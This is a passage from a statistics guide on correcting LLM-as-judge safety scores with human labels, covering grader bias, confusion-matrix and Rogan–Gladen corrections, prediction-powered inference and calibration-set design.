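The cutpoints $c_0$ and $c_1$ separate benign from neutral and neutral from harmful. A higher φ shifts labels toward harmful. In the running dataset, setting φ to 0 gives cutpoints of 0.41 and 1.73. A grader 0.5 stricter on this scale would label 23% of the responses harmful, 30% neutral and 48% benign, which raises the score from 0.275 to about 0.375.

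The hierarchical model draws each grader's effect from a normal distribution, with separate means for human and automated graders. The difference between these means estimates how much stricter automated graders are than people. When a grader has few labels, the model also uses labels from other graders of the same type to estimate that grader's effect, and it gives a credible interval for every estimate. Extra terms can test whether a grader favors particular prompts or, as the table from Jung and colleagues suggests, particular models.

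The regression can also show why graders disagree. Dubois and colleagues simulate labels from the fitted model and compute Krippendorff's alpha for each simulation, which gives a distribution of alphas. They then remove each grader's average strictness and repeat the calculation. In their example, this adjustment raised alpha substantially from below zero, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness. If alpha had stayed low, random errors or disagreement about particular responses would have been the more likely cause.

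The examples all use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how well it works on real safety labels. With only three or four graders, the prior will also strongly influence the estimated spread between them.

### Why shared bias doesn't average out

Averaging over graders reduces errors that differ between them. In tests by Weng and colleagues, rewriting the policy changed different graders' verdicts on largely different cases. For every pair of graders, both changed their verdicts in fewer than 20% of the cases where at least one did. Averaging should work well for errors like these.

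Other errors can shift several graders' labels in the same direction. When Weng and colleagues put the conditions for a safe verdict before those for an unsafe one, three of their four small graders shifted toward safe. Graders may also share training data, or learn from similar guidelines to treat any mention of a dangerous topic as partly harmful. If every grader gives a neutral label to the 10 responses from the earlier example that people would call benign, the average is 0.275 instead of 0.25, and neither adding graders nor taking a majority vote corrects it.

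If each grader's error has variance *V* and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

$$\rho V + \frac{(1-\rho)V}{G}.$$

The first term doesn't shrink as *G* grows, and it doesn't appear in the data because the spread between graders reflects only (1 − ρ)*V*. For the four graders with a standard deviation of 0.036, if ρ is 0.5, the shared part also has a standard deviation of 0.036. Grader error alone then gives the average a standard error of about 0.040, but the variance-components model would give only 0.018. Greater agreement makes this underestimate worse, since graders with identical errors would produce no spread at all.

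The team can detect an error that the graders share only by using labels from outside the group, which in practice means human labels. People also disagree, however. In *VEILED-SH*, three peer-support workers judged whether a response to each of 30 messages should offer advice, and their agreement (AC1) was 0.07, close to chance, compared with 0.35 for three clinicians. The team should therefore have at least two people label each response without seeing the grader's label, and compare the grader–human kappa with the kappa between the humans.

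A human sample meant to measure or correct the grader's errors has to include responses on which all the graders agreed. The human review in *Beyond Creed* covered only responses with a disagreement or a BORDERLINE label. That is an efficient way to settle disputes, but nobody checked the responses that both graders called REFUSE, so any harmful ones among them stayed in the results as refusals.

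## Correcting the score with human labels

A large sample can produce a narrow interval around the wrong number. Suppose careful readers would call 10% of a model's responses harmful, 20% neutral and 70% benign, and the grader labels them with these probabilities:

| Readers' label | Grader: harmful | Grader: neutral | Grader: benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Neutral | 15% | 70% | 15% |
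| Benign | 1% | 9% | 90% |

Statisticians call this table a **confusion matrix**. The grader will label 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 12.2% of the responses harmful. With 2,000 responses, the routine 95% interval is 10.8% to 13.6%, which excludes the 10% that the readers labeled harmful. With neutral counted as half, the harmfulness score should be 0.20, but the grader's labels give 0.2295, with an interval of 0.214 to 0.245 that also excludes the correct value.

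To correct the score, the team needs a **calibration set**, a sample of responses labeled by both people and the grader. One method uses this set to estimate the grader's error rates and then reverses their effect on the score. Another finds how much higher or lower the human scores are on average than the grader's, and adjusts the score by that amount. Below, a response's "true" label is the one people would give it.

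### False alarms when harm is rare

With only two labels, harmful and not harmful, a grader's accuracy can be described by two numbers. Its **sensitivity** (Se) is the share of truly harmful responses that it labels harmful, and its **specificity** (Sp) is the share of all other responses that it labels not harmful.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 responses are truly harmful, and the grader has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98%. It flags 85 of the 100 harmful responses and 198 of the 9,900 others. Of these 283 flags, 70% are false, and the reported harmful rate is 2.8% instead of 1%.

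If θ is the true harmful rate, the share that the grader flags is

$$p = \text{Se}\,\theta + (1-\text{Sp})(1-\theta).$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that such a grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. Here, it overstates true rates below 11.8% and understates those above. A model with 30% harmful responses would appear to have 26.9%, so the gap between it and the 1% model shrinks from 29 points to 24.

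False alarms matter even more in tests that count an attack as successful if the grader flags any one of many responses. A grader with 98% specificity and independent errors has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) multiplied reported success rates by the grader's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. After this adjustment, the attack with the highest reported success rate in one comparison had the lowest. The adjustment corrects for false alarms but not for harmful responses the grader missed. In the example above, it gives 0.85%, which the team still has to divide by the sensitivity of 0.85 to get 1%.

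### The correction for two labels

Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which comes from medical screening:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}.$$

The denominator, Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often. At *J* = 0 the formula fails because the flags contain no information about the true rate.

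Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, provide error rates for a real safety grader. They tested whether harmful examples in a prompt lead a model to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader. Two people labeled 320 of the answers without seeing the grader's verdict or the experimental condition, and a third settled their six disagreements about misalignment. The published rates imply these counts:

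| Human label | Grader flags | Grader clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 40 | 7 | 47 |
| Not misaligned | 3 | 270 | 273 |

The sensitivity is 40/47 = 85.1% (95% interval 73.2% to 95.3%) and the specificity is 270/273 = 98.9% (97.6% to 100%). The grader's total of 43 is close to the human total of 47 because its 3 false alarms partly offset its 7 misses. If the true rate were 1%, the same grader's measured rate would be about 1.9%.

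If this grader labeled 30 of the 200 responses in the running dataset as harmful, the corrected harmful rate is (0.15 + 0.989 − 1)/0.840 = 16.5%.

The standard error has to include the uncertainty in all three inputs. A small error in *p* changes the estimate by 1/*J* times that error. For the specificity the multiplier is (1 − θ)/*J*, and for the sensitivity it is −θ/*J*. If the calibration set is separate from the graded responses, the variances add:

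$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}\right],$$

where *n* is the number of graded responses, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of truly harmful and harmless responses in the calibration set. The standard error is 0.032, and the interval runs from 10.2% to 22.9%, compared with 10.1% to 19.9% before the correction. Grading 20,000 responses instead of 200 would reduce the standard error only to 0.012, because the calibration set would still have just 47 harmful responses.

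This interval relies on a normal approximation. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that this makes Rogan and Gladen's original version perform poorly. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version that adds one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate, and about two of each to the grader's count.

They tested this interval with a simulated grader that marked answers correct or incorrect with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. They ran the simulation 10,000 times for each of 21 true rates from 0 to 1, using 1,000 graded answers and 200 calibration answers in each run. The corrected interval had close to 95% coverage at every rate. The uncorrected interval had almost no coverage except near the rate where the two kinds of error cancel.

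### The correction for three labels

With three labels, the team writes the confusion matrix with one column for each true label. Multiplying it by the true shares gives the grader's shares:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.122\\0.215\\0.663\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.85&0.15&0.01\\0.12&0.70&0.09\\0.03&0.15&0.90\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.10\\0.20\\0.70\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the grader's shares by the inverse of the matrix recovers the true shares:

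$$\begin{pmatrix}1.213&-0.263&0.013\\-0.207&1.505&-0.148\\-0.006&-0.242&1.135\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.122\\0.215\\0.663\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.10\\0.20\\0.70\end{pmatrix}.$$

A simpler way to correct the harmfulness score is to replace the usual label values of 1, 0.5 and 0 with corrected values and average these over all responses. Adding the top row of the inverse to half the middle row gives the corrected values, which are 1.110 for harmful, 0.490 for neutral and −0.061 for benign. For the running dataset, which has 30 harmful, 50 neutral and 120 benign labels, the corrected score is (30 × 1.110 + 50 × 0.490 − 120 × 0.061)/200 = 0.252 instead of 0.275.

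The corrected values also lead to a convenient formula for the variance. Among responses with true label *j*, their average equals the true value of that label, so an error in column *j* of the matrix affects the score in proportion to the true share π*ⱼ*:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{s_c^2}{n} + \sum_j \frac{\pi_j^2\,V_j}{m_j}.$$

Here *s*_c² is the variance of the corrected values over the graded responses, *V*ⱼ is their variance among calibration responses with true label *j*, and *m*ⱼ is the number of those responses. With a calibration set of 30 harmful, 60 neutral and 210 benign responses, the corrected score for the running dataset has a standard error of 0.034 and an interval from 0.186 to 0.318. For the example with 2,000 graded responses, the standard error is 0.016, and more than two thirds of the variance comes from the calibration set.

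Merging neutral and benign allows a simpler two-label formula, but the grader's specificity then depends on how many responses are neutral, because the grader in the example flags 15% of neutral responses and only 1% of benign ones. With 20% neutral and 70% benign responses, the specificity is 95.9%. Suppose the team uses that figure for another model, whose responses are 10% harmful, 5% neutral and 85% benign. The grader flags 10.1% of them, which is close to the true 10%, but the two-label correction lowers the estimate to 7.4%. The three-label correction gives 10%.

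More labels need more calibration data, however. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers with six possible ratings, from strong reject to strong accept, and a grader that favored the middle ratings. They estimated the confusion matrix from 200 calibration papers and averaged ten runs:

| Rating | True count | Grader's count | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reject | 50 | 39.8 | 53.7 |
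| Reject | 150 | 127.1 | 149.9 |
| Weak reject | 300 | 321.6 | 279.9 |
| Weak accept | 250 | 311.7 | 264.5 |
| Accept | 200 | 156.5 | 195.0 |
| Strong accept | 50 | 43.2 | 57.0 |

The correction removed most of the bias in four of the six categories, but little of it in "weak reject" and none in "strong accept". A team would also have only one run, not an average of ten. The ten-run average of the corrected "weak reject" count had a standard error of 11.8, so the count from a single run typically varies by about 37 papers, which is more than the bias the correction is meant to remove.

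### Rare labels and impossible estimates

When a true label is rare, its column of the confusion matrix is poorly estimated. If 1% of responses are harmful, a random calibration set of 300 contains about three harmful ones. If the grader misses just one of three, its estimated sensitivity falls from 100% to 67%.

The inverse is also unstable if the grader barely distinguishes two labels. Suppose the grader in the example labels truly neutral responses 3% harmful, 17% neutral and 80% benign, much as it labels benign ones. If random variation moves one percentage point of its labels from benign to neutral, the corrected neutral share rises by 12.6 points, compared with 1.7 points for the original matrix. The corrected harmful share changes by only 0.3 points, so the team can still report the harmful share, but the neutral share is unreliable. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories,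 or assuming the grader confuses only neighboring labels.

Corrected shares can also fall below 0 or above 1. If a grader with 98% specificity flags only 1% of responses, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is −1.2%, because false alarms alone should have led it to flag about 2% of harmless responses. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) reports that the estimate is often negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, three of four corrected rates for one catalog were negative because specificity for that catalog was estimated from only three labels.

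It is reasonable to replace a negative point estimate with 0, but the report should still include the upper limit. Another option is to estimate the true rate and the error rates together, keeping each between 0 and 1. The Bayesian version gives each rate a prior, as in the earlier section on small samples. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used this approach to estimate the difference between two conditions with 48 calibration items each, and the interval still included zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes constrained maximum likelihood instead.

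The bootstrap can account for sampling error in both the graded responses and the calibration set if every repetition resamples both, recalculates the error rates and applies the correction again. Resampling only the graded responses treats the error rates as exact. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a comparison of human and AI reviews, resampled its 82 papers as clusters in each of 10,000 repetitions. It also drew a new sensitivity and specificity each time, using the results of its 70 similar and 94 dissimilar calibration pairs. If the calibration responses answer the same prompts as the graded ones, the two samples aren't independent, so each repetition has to resample prompts and keep all the labels for each prompt together.

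### Prediction-powered inference

The team can also correct the average score without estimating a confusion matrix. If *G* is the grader's score for a response and *H* is the human one, then on average *H* = *G* + (*H* − *G*). *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) estimates the two parts from different samples:

$$\hat S = \bar G_{\text{graded}} + \overline{(H-G)}_{\text{labeled}}, \qquad \text{SE}^2 = \frac{s_G^2}{n} + \frac{s_{H-G}^2}{m},$$

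where *n* is the number of responses with only a grader label and *m* is the number that people have labeled too. The method works for any numeric score, so three labels need no special treatment.

Suppose people label another 100 randomly chosen responses from the model in the running dataset, scoring 14 half a point lower than the grader does, 6 half a point higher and 80 the same. The average difference is −0.04, and its variance per response is 0.049. The corrected score is 0.275 − 0.04 = 0.235, with a standard error of √(0.1376/200 + 0.049/100) = 0.034 and an interval from 0.168 to 0.302. With 20,000 graded responses instead of 200, the standard error would be 0.022.

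A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the grader's contribution by a weight λ:

$$\hat S_\lambda = \bar H_{\text{labeled}} + \lambda\left(\bar G_{\text{graded}} - \bar G_{\text{labeled}}\right).$$

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and λ = 0 gives the average of the human labels alone. The best weight is the covariance of *H* and *G* divided by the variance of *G*, times *n*/(*n* + *m*). A grader unrelated to human judgment gets a weight near 0. In large samples, PPI++ is therefore never less precise than the human labels alone.

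These are the expected results for the example at the start of the section, with 2,000 graded responses and 300 random human labels:

| Method | Score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader only | 0.2295 | 0.0078 | 0.214 to 0.245 |
| 300 human labels only | 0.200 | 0.0191 | 0.162 to 0.238 |
| Confusion matrix | 0.200 | 0.0162 | 0.168 to 0.232 |
| Prediction-powered | 0.200 | 0.0143 | 0.172 to 0.228 |
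| PPI++ | 0.200 | 0.0124 | 0.176 to 0.224 |

The confusion-matrix method is less precise because it uses the human labels only to estimate error rates, although a random labeled sample also provides direct evidence about the score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves for two labels that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, if the labeled responses are a random subset.

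*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) tested the method on R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations between users and AI agents with expert safety labels. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labeled 65.5% of the conversations unsafe, compared with 52.5% for the experts. In each of 1,000 repetitions, the researchers kept 100 expert labels and hid the rest. Intervals computed from the grader's labels alone almost always missed the experts' rate, while PPI++ intervals had the intended coverage.

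The gain in precision was modest. At 90% confidence, the average interval was 0.137 wide with PPI++ and 0.164 with the 100 expert labels alone. The 100 labels were thus worth about 143, or 157 when the team sampled separately from each of the five application areas. In general, *m* labels are worth

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 - \rho^2\,\frac{n}{n+m}},$$

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's scores and the human ones. GLIDE's *Case Study*, which documents the same experiment, gives a correlation of 0.59. Even with unlimited grading, 100 human labels would then be worth only about 153. A better grader would therefore help more than more graded responses.

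Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 human labels for intervals based on the normal approximation, and bootstrap methods for fewer. Fifty may not be enough when harm is rare. If people agree with the grader on all 50, the estimated correction and its variance are both 0, and the interval is the same as it would be without the correction. The true disagreement rate could still be as high as 5.8%, the one-sided 95% upper limit for 0 disagreements in 50 labels.

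### Which responses people should label

Prediction-powered inference requires a labeled sample that represents the responses the score describes. The confusion-matrix method instead requires stable error rates, meaning that a truly harmful response must be as likely to get each grader label in the calibration set as in the test. The share of harmful responses can differ between the calibration set and the test.

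Suppose the team in the opening example builds a calibration set with equal numbers of truly harmful, neutral and benign responses. The grader's score is on average 0.012 too low on this set but 0.030 too high on the real mix. Prediction-powered inference would then raise the score from 0.2295 to 0.241, further from the true 0.20. Correcting with the confusion matrix would still give 0.20.

Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where half the test answers were correct and the share of correct answers in the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the Rogan–Gladen estimate's bias stayed below 0.007 under similar shifts, while a method that translates continuous grader scores into predicted human labels was off by up to 0.14. But without a shift, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about nine times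 as wide as that method's, partly because *J* was only 0.44.

Stable error rates are a strong assumption too. Liu and colleagues had one person label another 80 answers from different experiments, deliberately including many difficult cases. The person found 34 misaligned answers, and the grader had flagged only 14 of them (41%). We can't estimate the grader's usual sensitivity from this sample, but it shows that the 85.1% from the main audit doesn't hold everywhere. If the sensitivity were 41% for the running dataset, the corrected harmful rate would be 35% instead of 16.5%.

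Lee and colleagues also calculate how to divide a fixed number of calibration labels between harmless and harmful responses. For the running dataset and Liu's grader, the best ratio is about 1.5 harmless responses for each harmful one, whereas the audit had 5.8. If 1% of responses are harmful and the grader has 85% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the best ratio is about 39 to 1, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. Nobody knows a response's true label until people read it, so this plan works best with existing labeled data.

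A team can use the grader's labels to choose which responses humans will label, for example 100 from each category. Calculating sensitivity directly from these 300 responses would give 92% instead of 85%, because the sample has too many responses that the grader flagged. To correct the score, the team should average the human scores within each grader label and weight each average by that label's share of the full test. In the example with 2,000 responses, this gives a standard error of 0.0122, slightly lower than PPI++ gives with randomly chosen responses.

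Labelers who see the grader's verdict, as they did in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, may be more likely to agree with it, which would make the grader look more accurate than it is.

### When human labels alone do better

Correcting the grader's score can give a wider interval than ignoring the grader and averaging the human labels. Lee and colleagues compared these options for the Rogan–Gladen estimate with unlimited grading. If sensitivity and specificity both equal *q*, the corrected estimate has the smaller variance when

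$$\theta(1-\theta) \ge \frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2}.$$

A grader with *q* = 85% never meets this condition. With *q* = 95%, the true rate has to be at least 6.3%, and with *q* = 99%, at least 1.0%. The condition is hardest to meet for safe models, because they give so few truly harmful responses that even a few false alarms add a lot of noise.

Lee and colleagues then tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close, so human-only labeling still had the lower variance. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons. Both benchmarks measure preferences, whereas Liu's grader measures safety. Liu's grader would meet the condition on responses like those in the main audit if the true rate is above about 2%.

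For the rare-harm example, with 1% harm, 10,000 graded responses and 500 random human labels, the approximate standard errors are:

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.80 |
| Prediction-powered | 0.67 |
| Human labels only | 0.45 |
| PPI++ | 0.39 |

PPI++ does best because it gives the grader a weight of only 0.28. Even so, a standard error of 0.39 percentage points is large for a rate of 1%, and about five harmful responses in the labeled sample are too few for a reliable normal interval. Estimating a rare harm rate precisely takes more human labels, whichever method a team uses.

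### Sharing one calibration set between models

Human labels are expensive, so a team may want to measure a grader's error rates once and use them for every model it tests. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this can lead to errors when comparing models.

Suppose models A and B both give 10% harmful responses and the grader's sensitivity is 85% for both. Its specificity is 98% for A but 95% for B, perhaps because B discusses dangers at length when it refuses. The grader flags 10.3% of A's responses and 13.0% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 10.0% and 13.3%, so the false difference grows from 2.7 to 3.3 points. Fiedler shows that shared calibration magnifies such errors by 1/*J*. PPI++ does not avoid this problem, because with another model's labels it would be unbiased only at the weight λ = 1/*J*, where it becomes the Rogan–Gladen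 estimate.

He tested this with two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions from MMLU-Pro, where the answer key supplies the true labels. For biology, with Mistral Large as the grader, the estimated differences in accuracy (Gemma minus Qwen) were:

| Method | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 0.048 | |
| Grader only | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
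| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.002 | −0.635 to 0.528 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | 0.149 | 0.059 to 0.237 |

The shared correction estimated a difference with the wrong sign and high apparent confidence, and its estimate was further from the true difference than the uncorrected one. Even PPI++ missed the true difference, though it had the right sign. The grader's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

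Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, together with the difference in *J* and its interval. If that interval excludes zero, the team shouldn't share calibration, but an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero and the true difference in accuracy was only 0.003, but the shared correction estimated that difference in accuracy at −0.089, with an interval from −0.156 to −0.030.

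This makes a shared calibration set much less attractive, since the team needs human labels for each model to check whether it can share them. Lee and colleagues' unbiasedness result doesn't contradict Fiedler's, because it assumes that the error rates are the same. There is reason to doubt this assumption for safety graders, given how differently Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol judged particular models' responses in the comparison described earlier. Labeling a separate random sample for each model is safer, ideally with the same prompts for all models so that the comparison stays paired.

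### Whose judgment counts as true

All these methods correct the grader's score toward the labels that human annotators gave, including the mistaken ones. Suppose the annotators label as harmful 90% of the responses that an expert panel would call harmful, and 3% of the rest. If the panel would call 1% of responses harmful, the annotators will label about 3.9% harmful. Every correction in this section would then estimate the 3.9% rate, and more labels from the same annotators would only narrow the interval around it.

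Agreement with a grader doesn't show that the human labels are good. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) studied ratings of mathematics lessons by 63 trained and certified raters. The ratings' reliability as a measure of differences between teachers was only about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some language models appeared better than human raters on standard agreement measures, but a closer analysis found spurious correlations and racial bias in both the models' ratings and the human ratings.

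Lee and colleagues assume that human annotators agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements, while Martinon and colleagues list such disagreement as an open problem. How much the disagreement matters depends on the task. In Liu's audit, the two annotators' labels gave rates of 14.7% and 14.1%, a difference far smaller than the sampling error. For the mental-health responses in *VEILED-SH*, replacing one clinician's policy with another's changed the result by up to 40 points, and no calibration set can show which clinician is right.

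A team can show this uncertainty by having several people label every calibration response and calculating a separate corrected score from each person's labels. It can also define the target as the average judgment of a group, so a response scores 0.67 if two of three annotators call it harmful and the third calls it benign. Prediction-powered inference can use these fractions as human scores, but a confusion matrix requires a single true label for each response.
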